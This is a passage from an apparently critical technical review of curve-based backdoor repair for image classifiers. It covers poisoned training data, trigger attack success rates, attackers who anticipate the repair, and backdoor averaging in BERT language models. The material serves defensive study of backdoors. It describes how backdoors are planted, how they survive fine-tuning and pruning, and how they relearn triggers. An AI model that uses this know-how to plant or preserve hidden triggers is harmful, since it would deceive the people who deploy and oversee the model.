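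The rule can also fail when repair data is scarce. In the VGG experiment on CIFAR-10, the first endpoint had a clean accuracy of 85%. At t = 0.1, clean accuracy was 5 points lower with 500 repair images, 8 points lower with 250 and 22 points lower with 50. A defender who accepts an accuracy drop of at most 6 points with 250 images, or at most 10 points with 50, would have to choose a model closer to the endpoint than t = 0.1. The ASR falls from nearly 100% to nearly zero in that part of the curve, so the chosen model might still have the backdoor.

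Fifty images are also too few to measure accuracy well. An estimate of 63% has a standard error of about 7 points, which is more than the first limit and more than half of the second. Zhao and colleagues saw large deviations at this sample size and advise using more data for cross-validation.

In the patent application, Chen and colleagues describe a program that searches along the curve, using a minimum accuracy set by the user. The program starts a short distance from an endpoint, for example at t = 0.05, and moves towards the middle in steps of the same size as long as the networks meet the minimum. It returns the last network that does, or the midpoint if it gets that far. If the first network falls short, the program can report an error, and the user then has to lower the minimum, collect more data or risk using the original model.

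The search goes as far from the endpoint as accuracy allows because, according to Chen and colleagues, the ASR typically keeps falling until t = 0.5. In the ResNet results, however, the ASR is about as low at t = 0.2 as at t = 0.4, so going farther would reduce accuracy without making the backdoor less effective. The extra distance could still be worthwhile in case another backdoor fades more slowly along the curve.

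Chen and colleagues also allow the simpler option of using a fixed position, such as 0.1 or 0.9, every time. In their comparisons with other repair methods, Zhao and colleagues used t = 0.1 for the VGG on CIFAR-10, 0.2 for the ResNet on both datasets and 0.7 for the VGG on SVHN. Unlike a defender, they could see the ASR at each of these positions.

### Other endpoints, a harder dataset and another attack

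Zhao and colleagues also connected two VGG networks trained on different poisoned datasets, since endpoints trained on the same one are a special case. The attacker had poisoned 30% of the training images for one network and 10% for the other. The backdoor again disappeared quickly along the curve. They say the datasets differed in the number of poisoned images, so it is unclear what would happen if two attackers used different triggers.

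They also repeated the main experiment with a VGG on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, and reported that the curve still removed the backdoor.

The same procedure worked against error injection, an attack that doesn't use a trigger. The attacker edits the weights of a trained network so that it misclassifies a few chosen images. Zhao and colleagues edited two networks so that each gave chosen wrong labels to the same four images, while trying to leave their answers on 996 others unchanged. In the VGG trained on CIFAR-10, none of the four errors remained at t = 0.1, even when they trained the curve with only 50 images. Fine-tuning also removed the errors, so for this network the curve's advantage was higher clean accuracy.

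The curve did not help against adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that even an untampered network misclassifies them. When Zhao and colleagues joined two networks trained to resist such images, the networks along the curve were less resistant than the endpoints.

### An attacker who expects the repair

Zhao and colleagues tested the method against an attacker who prepares the two models knowing how the defender will train the curve, but who has no access to the clean repair data. The defender's curve still repaired most of the networks between t = 0.25 and t = 0.75.

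With 2,500 repair images, the network at t = 0.27 had a clean accuracy of 90% and an ASR of 3.8%. Fine-tuning achieved 88% and 4.1% against the same attack, so the curve did only slightly better.

The attack narrowed the range of t with low ASR, which had run from 0.1 to 0.9 in the ordinary experiments. A defender could therefore no longer count on the network at t = 0.1 to have a low ASR, which is a practical reason to go further along the curve than the ordinary results seem to require.

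An attacker could also release two models that are identical or nearly identical. Zhao and colleagues advise the defender to treat such a pair as a single model and use the one-model version of the repair.

### The one-model version

A defender who has only the suspect model can fine-tune a copy of it on clean repair data and use the copy as the second endpoint. The original is at t = 0 and the copy at t = 1, and the rest of the procedure is unchanged. This makes the method more widely usable, since someone who downloads a model often has only that one.

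Zhao and colleagues tested this version with a VGG on CIFAR-10. They fine-tuned the copy on 2,000 images for 100 epochs, and the trigger then no longer caused any misclassification. The curve therefore ran from a backdoored network to one that fine-tuning had already repaired. In their example, they trained the curve with 250 images, and at t = 0.25 the attack failed on every triggered image. Clean accuracy at that point was lower than at t = 1.

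It is hard to see what the curve added here. Before training it, the defender already had the network at t = 1, which had no working backdoor and was more accurate than the one at t = 0.25. The defender therefore gains nothing from a repaired network near t = 0, though Zhao and colleagues emphasise how quickly the backdoor disappears along the curve.

Training the curve would be worthwhile if fine-tuning failed to remove the backdoor but the networks between the endpoints were still clean. Chen and colleagues argue in the patent application that light fine-tuning is generally not enough to remove a backdoor, and that the curve yields safe models even when both endpoints are tainted. The experiments with two separately trained models support the second claim for endpoints of that kind. But the one-model test can't show that the curve works when fine-tuning fails, because fine-tuning succeeded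 in that test.

The 250-image example is even harder to judge because it uses 2,000 clean images to fine-tune the copy but only 250 to train the curve. A defender who had 2,000 images would have no reason to train the curve on fewer. A fairer test would use the same small dataset for both steps, preferably one too small for fine-tuning to remove the backdoor, and check whether any network on the curve beats the fine-tuned copy on clean accuracy and ASR together.

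## How much clean data the method needed, and the first comparison with fine-tuning and pruning

Zhao and colleagues trained their curves on sets of 2,500, 1,000, 500, 250 and 50 clean images. CIFAR-10 and SVHN both have ten classes, so the largest set holds about 250 images per class and the smallest about five. The largest set is one twentieth the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, and later comparisons use sets of the same size. The table shows results against the single-target attack for the networks they kept from these curves. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by ASR, in percent.

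| Dataset and network | Position t | 2,500 images | 1,000 | 500 | 250 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 0.1 | 88 / 1.1 | 83 / 0.8 | 80 / 1.5 | 77 / 3.3 | 63 / 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.2 | 87 / 0.6 | 83 / 1.2 | 80 / 1.3 | 77 / 2.3 | 67 / 5.3 |
| SVHN, ResNet | 0.2 | 96 / 2.5 | 94 / 3 | 93 / 3.6 | 89 / 4.3 | 82 / 16 |
| SVHN, VGG | 0.7 | 95 / 2 | 93 / 6 | 91 / 2 | 87 / 9 | 75 / 22 |

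The number of images mostly affects clean accuracy. For the VGG on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy falls from 88% to 63% as the set shrinks, while the ASR stays between 0.8% and 3.3%. Across the four combinations, clean accuracy drops by 3 to 8 points when the set shrinks from 2,500 images to 500, and by another 11 to 17 points when it shrinks to 50. With 500 images or more, the ASR never exceeds 6%.

On SVHN, part of the backdoor seems to survive when the defender has only 50 images, with an ASR of 16% for the ResNet and 22% for the VGG. Ordinary error could explain some of this, but probably only a small part for the ResNet. It misclassifies 18% of clean images, and if those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, only about 2% of images would get the attacker's label.

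The same calculation gives about 3% for the VGG, which may be too low. Zhao and colleagues also trained a VGG from scratch on 50 images, and it gave the target label to 13% of triggered images even though it never had a backdoor. But that network got 75% of clean images wrong, three times as many as the network from the curve, so ordinary error probably doesn't account for the whole 22%.

The VGG on SVHN, taken at t = 0.7, is also the network farthest from its endpoints. The control point θ makes up 42% of the mixture there, compared with 18% at t = 0.1. Yet this network kept more of its backdoor than the VGG on CIFAR-10 did at t = 0.1, so a larger share of newly trained weights doesn't guarantee a lower ASR.

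### The cost of going further along the curve

The networks in the table come from positions where clean accuracy was still fairly high. Zhao and colleagues also did ten repeated runs with a ResNet on CIFAR-10 at all five data sizes, which show the results at other positions. The table gives the average clean accuracy in percent.

| Position t | 2,500 images | 1,000 | 500 | 250 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
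| 0.2 | 87.0 | 83.0 | 80.4 | 78.4 | 69.0 |
| 0.4 | 80.5 | 73.5 | 67.7 | 62.1 | 40.5 |
| 0.6 | 78.8 | 71.6 | 64.8 | 58.8 | 36.9 |
| 0.8 | 85.4 | 81.8 | 78.8 | 76.8 | 64.0 |

Clean accuracy is lowest at t = 0.6 for every data size, where it drops from about 79% with 2,500 images to about 37% with 50. Moving from t = 0.2 to t = 0.6 lowers accuracy by 8 points with the largest set and 32 with the smallest. The average ASR is between 0.8% and 3.2% at all four positions and all five sizes, so the move gives the defender no measurable extra protection.

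Scarce data therefore lowers accuracy overall and also makes it harder to choose a position on the curve. With 50 images, clean accuracy drops by about 14 points for each step of 0.1 between t = 0.2 and t = 0.4. A defender who goes slightly too far loses a lot of accuracy, and 50 images are too few to measure that loss reliably.

The standard deviation of clean accuracy over the ten runs was at most 1.4 points with 250 images or more, and up to 2.9 with 50. These figures probably understate how much results vary in practice. At t = 0.2 with 50 images, the ten runs had an average ASR of 2.6%, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. The main comparison gives 5.3% for the same architecture, dataset, position and number of images, about five standard deviations higher. The ten runs differed in the curve's starting point and learning rate. With only five images per class, which images the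 defender has could matter just as much.

### Fine-tuning on the same images

Zhao and colleagues compared the curve with several simpler repairs, of which fine-tuning was the strongest. To fine-tune, they trained a backdoored network on the same clean images for 100 epochs, as many as for the curve. The cells again show clean accuracy and ASR in percent.

| Dataset and network | 2,500 images | 1,000 | 500 | 250 | 50 |
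|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 84 / 1.5 | 82 / 0.9 | 78 / 0.5 | 74 / 1.9 | 46 / 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 85 / 0.7 | 84 / 8.7 | 83 / 19 | 83 / 20 | 72 / 18 |
| SVHN, ResNet | 96 / 14 | 94 / 7 | 91 / 29 | 89 / 63 | 76 / 60 |
| SVHN, VGG | 93 / 11 | 92 / 10 | 90 / 13 | 89 / 30 | 77 / 61 |

For the VGG on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning removes the backdoor as well as the curve does but loses more accuracy on clean images. The difference is 1 to 4 points with 250 images or more. With 50 images, the fine-tuned network has 46% accuracy and the network from the curve has 63%, a difference of 17 points.

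On SVHN, the curve's advantage over fine-tuning is a lower ASR. With 250 images, the fine-tuned ResNet and the ResNet from the curve both have a clean accuracy of 89%, so a defender could not tell them apart by testing them on clean images. But the trigger still works on 63% of images in the fine-tuned network, compared with 4.3% in the one from the curve. In the VGG, fine-tuning leaves an ASR of at least 10% at every data size, and 61% with 50 images.

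The better method is less clear for the ResNet on CIFAR-10. With 1,000 images or fewer, fine-tuning keeps 1 to 6 points more clean accuracy than the curve, but it also keeps more of the backdoor. With 250 images, fine-tuning gives 83% clean accuracy and an ASR of 20%, while the curve gives 77% and 2.3%. A defender with good reason to suspect an attack would probably give up the six points, but one who thinks the model is most likely clean and wants a precaution that loses little accuracy might prefer fine-tuning.

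The curve's advantage over fine-tuning is more consistent in removing the backdoor than in clean accuracy. In 20 comparisons, its ASR is lower in 18 and higher by less than 1.5 points in the other two. Its clean accuracy is higher in 11, the same in 3 and lower in 6. Zhao and colleagues write that the curve keeps the ASR low and "consistently maintains superior accuracy on clean data" compared with the other repairs, but their own figures don't support the claim about accuracy.

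Small differences in these tables mean little. With 5,000 test images, a clean accuracy of 85% has a standard error of about half a percentage point, and variation between training runs adds to that. Zhao and colleagues report one figure for each fine-tuned network, and some of the figures look noisy. For example, the ResNet on SVHN has an ASR of 14% after fine-tuning on 2,500 images but 7% after fine-tuning on 1,000, although more clean data should help. The gap between 63% and 4.3% is probably too large to be noise of this sort.

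### Learning rates and chosen positions

Zhao and colleagues tested whether other settings would improve fine-tuning by varying the learning rate and the number of epochs for the VGG on CIFAR-10, with 2,500 and with 1,000 images. A high learning rate, such as 0.05, lowered the ASR quickly but could also greatly reduce clean accuracy. A rate of 0.01 preserved clean accuracy, but the ASR fell much more slowly and could still be high when training stopped.

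With 2,500 images, none of the fine-tuning runs matched the curve's clean accuracy of 88%. With 1,000 images, fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01 reached higher clean accuracy than the curve's 83%, but its ASR was still about 40%, compared with 0.8% for the curve. A badly chosen learning rate therefore doesn't fully explain the curve's lead on this network. The sweep didn't cover the ResNet or SVHN, which accounted for most of the backdoors that survived fine-tuning and might have benefited most from a higher rate.

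Zhao and colleagues conclude that a defender would struggle to choose a learning rate and a stopping point without seeing the ASR. This is a weakness of fine-tuning, but the defender must also choose a position t on the curve. Their rule accepts a fixed drop in clean accuracy, of 6 or 10 points depending on how well the defender can measure it. In the main comparison, however, they kept one position per combination for all five data sizes, even where clean accuracy fell by much more than the rule allows. So they did not tune the position for every cell, but they could see the ASR along the curves, and they reported only one result for each fine-tuned network.

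Which method works better can depend on the position chosen on the curve. With 2,500 images, the ResNet on CIFAR-10 has a clean accuracy of 87% at t = 0.2, compared with 85% for the fine-tuned network. At t = 0.4, the average over the ten runs is 80.5%. The ASR is under 1% for both the fine-tuned network and the curve at t = 0.4, so a defender who chose that position would have done better to fine-tune.

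Even so, if the main concern is the backdoor, the curve seems less sensitive to poor settings than fine-tuning. The ten runs used different learning rates for the curve, and the ASR stayed low at all four positions. A wrong choice of t mostly lowers accuracy, which the defender can at least estimate. Changing the learning rate for fine-tuning from 0.05 to 0.01 could leave a working backdoor, with a high ASR that the defender can't see. The two tests used different architectures, though, so their results aren't directly comparable.

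In a fairer test, the defender would choose the settings for both methods using clean accuracy alone. For instance, the defender could set the same limit on lost accuracy for each method, pick the position on the curve and the learning rate to stay within that limit, and only then measure the ASR. The 2020 experiments did not include such a test.

### Pruning by weight size

Zhao and colleagues pruned with Li and colleagues' weight-size rule, not Fine-Pruning. They removed about 60% of the VGG's parameters or 20% of the ResNet's, then retrained the remaining parameters on the clean images for 100 epochs. The cells give clean accuracy and ASR in percent.

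| Dataset and network | 2,500 images | 1,000 | 500 | 250 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 88 / 43 | 85 / 49 | 83 / 81 | 82 / 79 | 81 / 82 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 85 / 37 | 82 / 52 | 80 / 78 | 79 / 86 | 77 / 88 |
| SVHN, ResNet | 96 / 80 | 95 / 90 | 93 / 88 | 91 / 92 | 89 / 94 |
| SVHN, VGG | 94 / 75 | 92 / 69 | 91 / 78 | 89 / 86 | 86 / 91 |

Pruned networks keep their clean accuracy well. With 250 images or fewer, they are more accurate than the networks from the curve in all four combinations of network and dataset, by up to 18 points for the VGG on CIFAR-10. But the backdoor also survives pruning, with an ASR of 43% to 82% for that VGG and up to 94% for the ResNet on SVHN.

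These results are puzzling because the pruning procedure includes 100 epochs of training on clean images, as fine-tuning does. Fine-tuning alone reduced the VGG's ASR on CIFAR-10 to between 0.5% and 2.8%. Removing filters first should not make the same training so much less effective. It is also odd that the pruned VGG has a clean accuracy of 81% with 50 images, when the fine-tuned one, which lost no filters, has only 46%.

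A lower learning rate after pruning would explain both observations. In the fine-tuning sweep, low rates preserved clean accuracy but left the backdoor in place, and the pruning results show the same pattern. Li and colleagues retrained their pruned networks at a constant rate of 0.001, while even a rate of 0.01 removed backdoors slowly in the sweep. Zhao and colleagues don't give the rate they used after pruning, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, the comparison between pruning and fine-tuning mostly reflects the learning rates used to retrain the networks.

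The amount of pruning may also have mattered. Li and colleagues had removed 64% of the parameters from a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and retrained it on the full training set, after which its test error was 6.60%, slightly better than the original 6.75%. So the 60% that Zhao and colleagues removed may have been mostly capacity that the ordinary task didn't need, and may not have included the filters that carry the backdoor.

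Liu and colleagues got better results by ranking neurons by activity. They pruned three backdoored networks until clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4%. Even before fine-tuning, the ASR fell from 99% to 0% in a face recogniser whose trigger was a pair of sunglasses, from 77% to 13% in a speech recogniser, and from 98% to 35% in a traffic-sign detector. The ASR fell sharply only after they had removed 68% to 82% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer. These figures show that the weak pruning results of 2020 don't extend to pruning in general. We can't tell from them how Fine-Pruning would have compared with the curve, because the networks and attacks differ from those of 2020.

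### Training from scratch and adding noise

On CIFAR-10, a VGG trained from scratch on the clean images reaches only 50% clean accuracy with 2,500 images and 20% with 50. Training from scratch works better on SVHN, where a VGG reaches 88% with 2,500 images, but this is still 7 points lower than a model from the curve.

Zhao and colleagues also added random noise to the endpoints, with a standard deviation as large as the difference between the two models, and averaged the results over 50 attempts. The noisy VGGs on CIFAR-10 had clean accuracies of 21% and 24% and ASRs of 97% and 91%. For the ResNet on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell to 10–12%, about chance, with an ASR of at least 95%. A network that gave almost every image the target label would produce similar numbers, so the high ASR doesn't necessarily mean the trigger still works.

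Noise of this size destroys the network, but Zhao and colleagues didn't retrain it afterwards. The result therefore doesn't show whether less noise, followed by training on clean images, would repair the network.

### Results against the other attacks

The comparison with fine-tuning was closer when the attacker had prepared both models for the repair. That experiment used a VGG network on CIFAR-10. With 250 or more clean images, the network from the curve was 1 to 3 percentage points more accurate than the fine-tuned one, and with 50 images it was 6 points more accurate. Both methods had an attack success rate between 2.9% and 5.9% at every data size.

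With 50 images, both methods also kept more accuracy here than against the ordinary attack. The network from the curve reached 75% instead of 63%, and the fine-tuned network reached 69% instead of 46%. Since both improved, this attacker's endpoint models probably lose less accuracy when retrained on so few images. This may be because the attacker had trained them further while building a backdoored curve between them.

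The curve's advantage was clearest against error injection. It removed all four injected errors in every combination of dataset and architecture, even with 50 images. Its clean accuracy with 50 images was 77% for the ResNet on CIFAR-10 and 88% to 90% for the other combinations. Fine-tuning failed to remove one of the four errors in 7 of the 20 cases, and its clean accuracy was lower than the curve's in all 20.

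In the error-injection experiment on CIFAR-10, the VGG taken from a curve trained on 2,500 images had a clean accuracy of 92%. The two original networks had 88% and 86% before the attacker edited them, and 78% and 75% on the other clean images afterwards. It is hard to see how a curve trained on so few images could give a more accurate network than the unedited ones, and Zhao and colleagues don't explain it, so the absolute accuracies in this experiment deserve some caution.

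## Why attack success falls along the curve while clean accuracy holds

Training the curve lowers one quantity, the average loss on clean repair data over all positions t:

L(θ) = average over t of ℓ(φ(t))

Here ℓ is the loss of a single network on clean images. If a network anywhere on the curve misclassifies clean images, the average loss rises, so training moves θ to correct it. Triggered images do not enter the formula. If a change in θ stops the trigger from working but leaves the predictions on clean images unchanged, L(θ) stays the same, so minimizing it does not favor undoing the change.

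### A triggered-input loss in the two-weight example

The two-weight network from the curve-training example shows how the loss on triggered inputs can rise while the loss on clean inputs stays low. Its clean loss is (x² + y² − 1)², its endpoints are (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and its control point is (0, 2). Suppose its loss on triggered inputs is y². This loss measures how far the output is from the attacker's label, so a low value means the backdoor works.

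| Position t | Network (x, y) | Clean loss | Triggered-input loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | (−0.80, 0.36) | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 0.25 | (−0.50, 0.75) | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

On the straight line between the endpoints, y is always 0, so the backdoor works at every point, but the clean loss reaches 1 in the middle. Bending the path to lower the clean loss moves it away from y = 0, which raises the loss on triggered inputs as a side effect.

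The backdoor fails along the curve here only because the triggered-input loss is y². If that loss had the same formula as the clean loss, the backdoor would survive along the whole curve. It would also survive if the triggered-input loss were z², where z is a third weight that is 0 at both endpoints and has no effect on clean inputs. Clean images would give no gradient for z, so if θ started at the average of the endpoints, z would stay at 0. The dormant trigger neurons that Liu and colleagues described in fine-tuning are an example of this. The objective allows the triggered-input loss to rise but doesn't guarantee that it will.

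Real networks can have backdoored curves too. Zhao and colleagues tested an attacker who expected the repair and trained a curve on poisoned data, adjusting the endpoints along with θ. The ASR was above 95% at every position on this curve. The attacker's data was 90% clean, so the curve probably had a low clean loss too. Yet the defender's training on clean data produced a different curve between the same endpoints, and the backdoor didn't work along most of it.

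One plausible reason is that a triggered image is an ordinary image apart from a small patch. A network that has learned to recognise objects will usually recognise the object anyway, unless some of its weights detect the patch and override the normal answer. When Zhao and colleagues trained VGGs from scratch on clean CIFAR-10 images, the attack success rate was only 0.3% to 3.2%. A backdoor is therefore an extra mechanism that clean training doesn't maintain, and if something disrupts it, the network goes back to classifying the image by its object. This doesn't explain what disrupts the backdoor, or why moving a short way along the curve is enough to do it.

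### Random changes to the backdoored network

Distance from the attacker's weights does not remove a backdoor by itself. Zhao and colleagues made 1,000 copies of the backdoored network at t = 0 and added noise as large as the difference between the endpoints, the same noise they used in their comparison of repairs. The copies had low clean accuracy and a high ASR. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a defender is very unlikely to find a repaired network by chance.

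However, the noisy copies are much farther from the first endpoint than the networks they are meant to be compared with. With noise of this size, their average squared distance from the first endpoint equals the squared distance between the endpoints, so each copy is about as far away as the second endpoint. In the two-weight example, the network at t = 0.1 is only a fifth of that distance away. The same should roughly hold for real networks unless θ lies very far out. Noise about a fifth as large would give a closer comparison and might leave clean accuracy mostly intact.

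The high ASR may again come from ruined networks that tend to predict the target label, not from a working trigger. On SVHN, where Zhao and colleagues added noise of the same size to both endpoints, the ASR fell from nearly 100% to between 42% and 79%, with clean accuracy between 11% and 22%. The experiments show that not every large move repairs a network, but they explain little about why a move along the curve does.

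### Input gradients on clean and triggered images

The other explanation that Zhao and colleagues offer concerns input gradients. For a given image, the input gradient lists how much the loss would change if each pixel value changed slightly. They compared the gradients of networks along the curve with those of the endpoints, using a VGG on CIFAR-10. Their measure of the difference is

m = |s − 1| / 2

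where s is the cosine similarity of the two gradients. Gradients in the same direction have s = 1 and m = 0, gradients at right angles have m = 0.5, and opposite gradients have m = 1.

At each position, they looked at the distance to whichever endpoint was more similar. It was consistently larger for triggered images than for clean ones. They connect this with the network's behaviour through a first-order approximation, which estimates the loss at an image x from the loss and gradient at a nearby image xᵢ:

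ℓ(x | w_t) ≈ ℓ(xᵢ | w_t) + ∇ℓ(xᵢ | w_t) · (x − xᵢ)

If the first term is the same for every network on the curve, two networks can differ near xᵢ only through their gradients. An interior network should then behave like an endpoint when their gradients are close. By this argument, the interior networks resemble the endpoints on clean images and differ from them on triggered ones.

The argument depends on the loss at xᵢ being constant along the curve, which Zhao and colleagues assume because mode connectivity gives a flat loss. For clean images this is a fair approximation, at least when there is enough repair data. For triggered images it contradicts the result they want to explain. A network that doesn't choose the attacker's label gives it a probability of at most one half, so its loss for that label is at least 0.69, while a confident backdoored network has a loss near zero. The loss therefore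 can't stay constant while the ASR falls from 99.9% to about 1%. Measuring the loss against the true label doesn't solve the problem, because that loss decreases as the ASR falls.

A stronger form of the assumption would rule out the measured differences. In a proof about adversarial examples in the same paper, Zhao and colleagues assume that the loss is constant along the curve for every input. They differentiate with respect to the input and conclude that the length of the gradient is also constant. The same step shows that the gradient's direction is constant, which would make m zero everywhere.

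The measurement doesn't depend on any of this, but it mostly describes the repair rather than explaining it. A backdoored network's loss on a triggered image depends heavily on the pixels of the patch. Once a network no longer responds to the patch, its loss depends on the object instead, so its gradient has to look different. This is true whether the network came from a curve, from fine-tuning or from training on clean data from the start. Testing whether curves have a distinct effect would require at least the value of m for a fine-tuned network with an equally low ASR, which Zhao and colleagues don't report.

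### Forgetting through training on clean images

The control point trains on clean images for 100 epochs, so training the curve may be an indirect way of fine-tuning. This could fully explain the result for the VGG on CIFAR-10, where ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoor as effectively as the curve did.

The SVHN results are harder to explain by forgetting, since fine-tuning left more of the backdoor in place than the curve did after the same number of epochs on the same amount of clean data. If forgetting was responsible, training the curve must have caused more of it than fine-tuning did.

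With equal gradients and learning rates, each step of curve training would move the network at t = 0.1 only about 6% as far as a step of fine-tuning. In fine-tuning, each step changes the network by the learning rate times the gradient. In curve training, the gradient is first multiplied by θ's share at the position drawn, which averages one third. The resulting change in θ is then multiplied by θ's share at t = 0.1, which is 0.18, to give the change in the network there.

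However, the two methods are unlikely to produce equal gradients. Fine-tuning starts from a network that already does well on clean images, so its gradients are small. Curve training starts with a path through very bad networks, which produce large gradients until θ has moved a long way. A trigger neuron that outputs zero on every clean image in the original network might also become active in these bad networks, because the layers before it have changed. Training on clean images could then alter its weights. This would explain how curve training could affect a backdoor that fine-tuning leaves unchanged, but nobody seems to have tested it.

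Forgetting also doesn't describe what happens on some of the curves. In their ten repeated runs on CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues started from random initialisations. If θ begins as random weights, it has no backdoor to forget and learns only from clean images. The backdoor can then come only from the endpoints, so an explanation has to show why their share of the mixture doesn't keep it working.

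### Batch-normalisation statistics from clean images

Some of the effect might come from batch normalisation rather than the weights. The 2018 procedure recomputes the means and standard deviations for each network on the curve, and a defender has only clean images to compute them from. The backdoored endpoint's stored values came from training data in which 10% of the images carried the trigger, so replacing them changes how strongly the network responds to the trigger.

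The response could easily become stronger, though. Suppose a neuron's output has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean images, and the trigger adds 10. On the poisoned training set, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 3.2, so normalisation turns a typical triggered output of 10 into 2.8. Normalising with statistics from clean images alone leaves it at 10. Later layers might respond differently to such a large value, but there is no general reason to expect the backdoor to fail.

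Zhao and colleagues don't mention batch normalisation. If they followed the 2018 procedure at every position, they also replaced the statistics of the endpoints, where the ASR remained close to 100%, so the replacement alone is unlikely to be the cause. The backdoor also disappeared from the VGG curves, and the original VGG design has no batch normalisation, although many later versions add it. A simple, direct test would be to replace the statistics of a backdoored ResNet using clean images, leave its weights unchanged and measure the ASR.

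### Triggers encoded in different neurons

Two networks trained separately on the same poisoned data learn the same trigger but may detect it with different neurons, so averaging their weights could break both detectors. Suppose the triggered-input loss in the small example is (z² − 1)², where the third weight z is 1 at the first endpoint and −1 at the second. The loss is 0 at both endpoints, so the backdoor works there. Clean images give no gradient for z, so if θ starts at the average of the endpoints, training leaves its z at 0. The network at position t then has z = 1 − 2t, and its triggered-input loss is 0.13 at t = 0.1 and 1 at the midpoint.

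Mixing weights disrupts recognition of clean images in the same way, which is why models on the straight line between two separately trained networks perform so badly. The defender trains θ to restore that recognition, but nothing in the training restores the trigger's effect. This account fits the training objective, which measures only the loss on clean images.

Mixing the weights might also explain why the ASR falls so close to the endpoint. At t = 0.1, the first network's weights enter the mixture multiplied by 0.81. In a plain network whose neurons pass on positive inputs unchanged, multiplying every layer's weights by 0.81 shrinks a signal by that factor at each layer. If the other weights in the mixture don't carry the trigger's signal, only 0.81¹⁶, or about 3%, of it is left after the VGG's 16 layers. Signals from ordinary objects would shrink just as much, but training θ makes up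 for that. This calculation is rough because it ignores the constant term that each neuron adds, and batch normalisation or a ResNet's shortcut connections would offset much of the shrinkage.

*Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* comes closest to a direct test. Loss on triggered images rose along a curve to a copy of the network with reordered neurons, but stayed low along a curve to a fine-tuned copy in the same loss basin. Both curves were trained on clean data, so forgetting alone can't explain the difference. But the curve to the reordered copy also had higher loss on clean images, so some of the damage to the backdoor may have been general damage to the network.

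### Paths and averages without curve training

Measuring the ASR along an untrained path would separate the effect of mixing from the effect of clean training. This would take almost no extra compute, because a curve whose θ starts at the average of the endpoints is a straight line before training. At t = 0.1, that line consists of 90% of the first network and 10% of the second. If the ASR had already collapsed there, mixing would be enough to break the trigger, but if it were still near 100%, the drop on the trained curve would have to come from training θ. No published experiment appears to report the ASR along such a line for two separately trained image networks with the same trigger, but two studies come close.

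*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) measured the attack success rate (ASR) on straight lines between a backdoored network and repaired versions of it. The repairs included several pruning and fine-tuning methods and, for comparison, an ideal repair in which the defender knows the trigger and fine-tunes on triggered images with the correct labels. For the ordinary repairs, the ASR rose above 20% once the backdoored network made up more than half of the mixture. With the ideal repair, the ASR was at most 2% at that point and remained low until the backdoored share exceeded 80%.

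At t = 0.1 on an MCR curve, the backdoored endpoint's share is about the same, 81%, and the ASR there was 1.1% for the VGG on CIFAR-10. Mixing in a small share of other weights can therefore stop a trigger, but the effect depends heavily on which weights they are. MCR's control point probably lies much farther from the backdoored network than an ordinary repaired copy does, so an 18% share of it is a bigger change. The comparison is loose because the networks and attacks differ, and the far end of each line in Min and colleagues' experiments no longer had a working backdoor.

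Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, averaged the weights of backdoored language models. Most of their experiments used BERT, a pretrained language model, which they fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They averaged five copies, each with a backdoor that used a different trigger. In the averaged model, the ASR fell from 100% to 17.3% for a trigger made of rare words and from 100% to 4.0% for an inserted sentence. Clean accuracy was 92.9%, matching the separate models. The averaged model had no further training and BERT doesn't use batch normalisation, so neither clean training nor new batch-normalisation statistics can explain these results.

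Arora and colleagues explain that when several models are averaged, only a minority of them contain any given backdoor, whereas all of them share the ordinary task. This explanation doesn't directly apply to the 2020 experiments, because both endpoints had the same trigger. It could still apply if the two networks detected the trigger with different neurons, since each detector would then be present in only one network.

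Simple dilution is also quite weak with only two models. When Arora and colleagues averaged the model with the rare-word backdoor and a clean model trained on the same reviews, the ASR was still 59.3%. With a clean model trained on a different set of film reviews, it was 99.5%. The backdoor often survived in these averages even though half of the weights came from a clean model, while on the MCR curve the ASR was about 1% with less than a fifth of the mixture coming from elsewhere. All the BERT copies started from the same trained model, so their neurons probably still matched, unlike those of two image networks trained from separate random starts.

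The available evidence suggests that mixing mismatched networks lowers both clean accuracy and attack success, and that training on clean data restores only clean accuracy. Forgetting probably contributes as well in cases where fine-tuning alone also removes the backdoor. How much each effect contributes is unknown.

### A low ASR with the backdoor's features still present

Each of these accounts explains why the trigger stops changing the network's answer, but the network may still retain what it learned about the trigger. Min and colleagues tested for this by training repaired networks for five more epochs on 1,000 images, a few of them triggered and labelled as the attacker wants. A network that had never had a backdoor did not learn one from so few examples. Networks repaired with two of the strongest methods, one based on pruning and one on fine-tuning, returned to average ASRs of about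 82% and 85%. After the ideal repair, the average ASR on a ResNet-18 rose only from 1.3% to 2.2%.

They did not test MCR, but its network at t = 0.1 might also relearn the trigger quickly, since it is still mostly made of the attacker's weights. If mixing only weakens the trigger's signal, as in the calculation above, a little training on triggered images could restore it.

Min and colleagues also designed a repair called Path-Aware Minimization. At each step, it moves from the current network a short way back towards the backdoored one, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the current network. MCR similarly updates θ with gradients from mixtures of θ and the backdoored endpoints. After the same retraining on triggered images, the average ASR for the ResNet-18 was 4.6%. However, Path-Aware Minimization trains on reconstructed triggers with correct labels as well as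 on clean images, so this result doesn't show that clean images alone would have the same effect.

### Why clean accuracy is lowest near the middle

The dip in clean accuracy must depend on how little data the defender has, not only on distance from the endpoints, which is the reason Zhao and colleagues give. The middles of the 2018 Bézier curves were also far from both endpoints, but training on the full training set made them nearly as accurate as the endpoints.

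Rewriting the curve, as *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* does for its theoretical analysis, makes the reason clearer:

φ(t) = (1 − t)w₁ + t·w₂ + 2t(1 − t)(θ − ½(w₁ + w₂))

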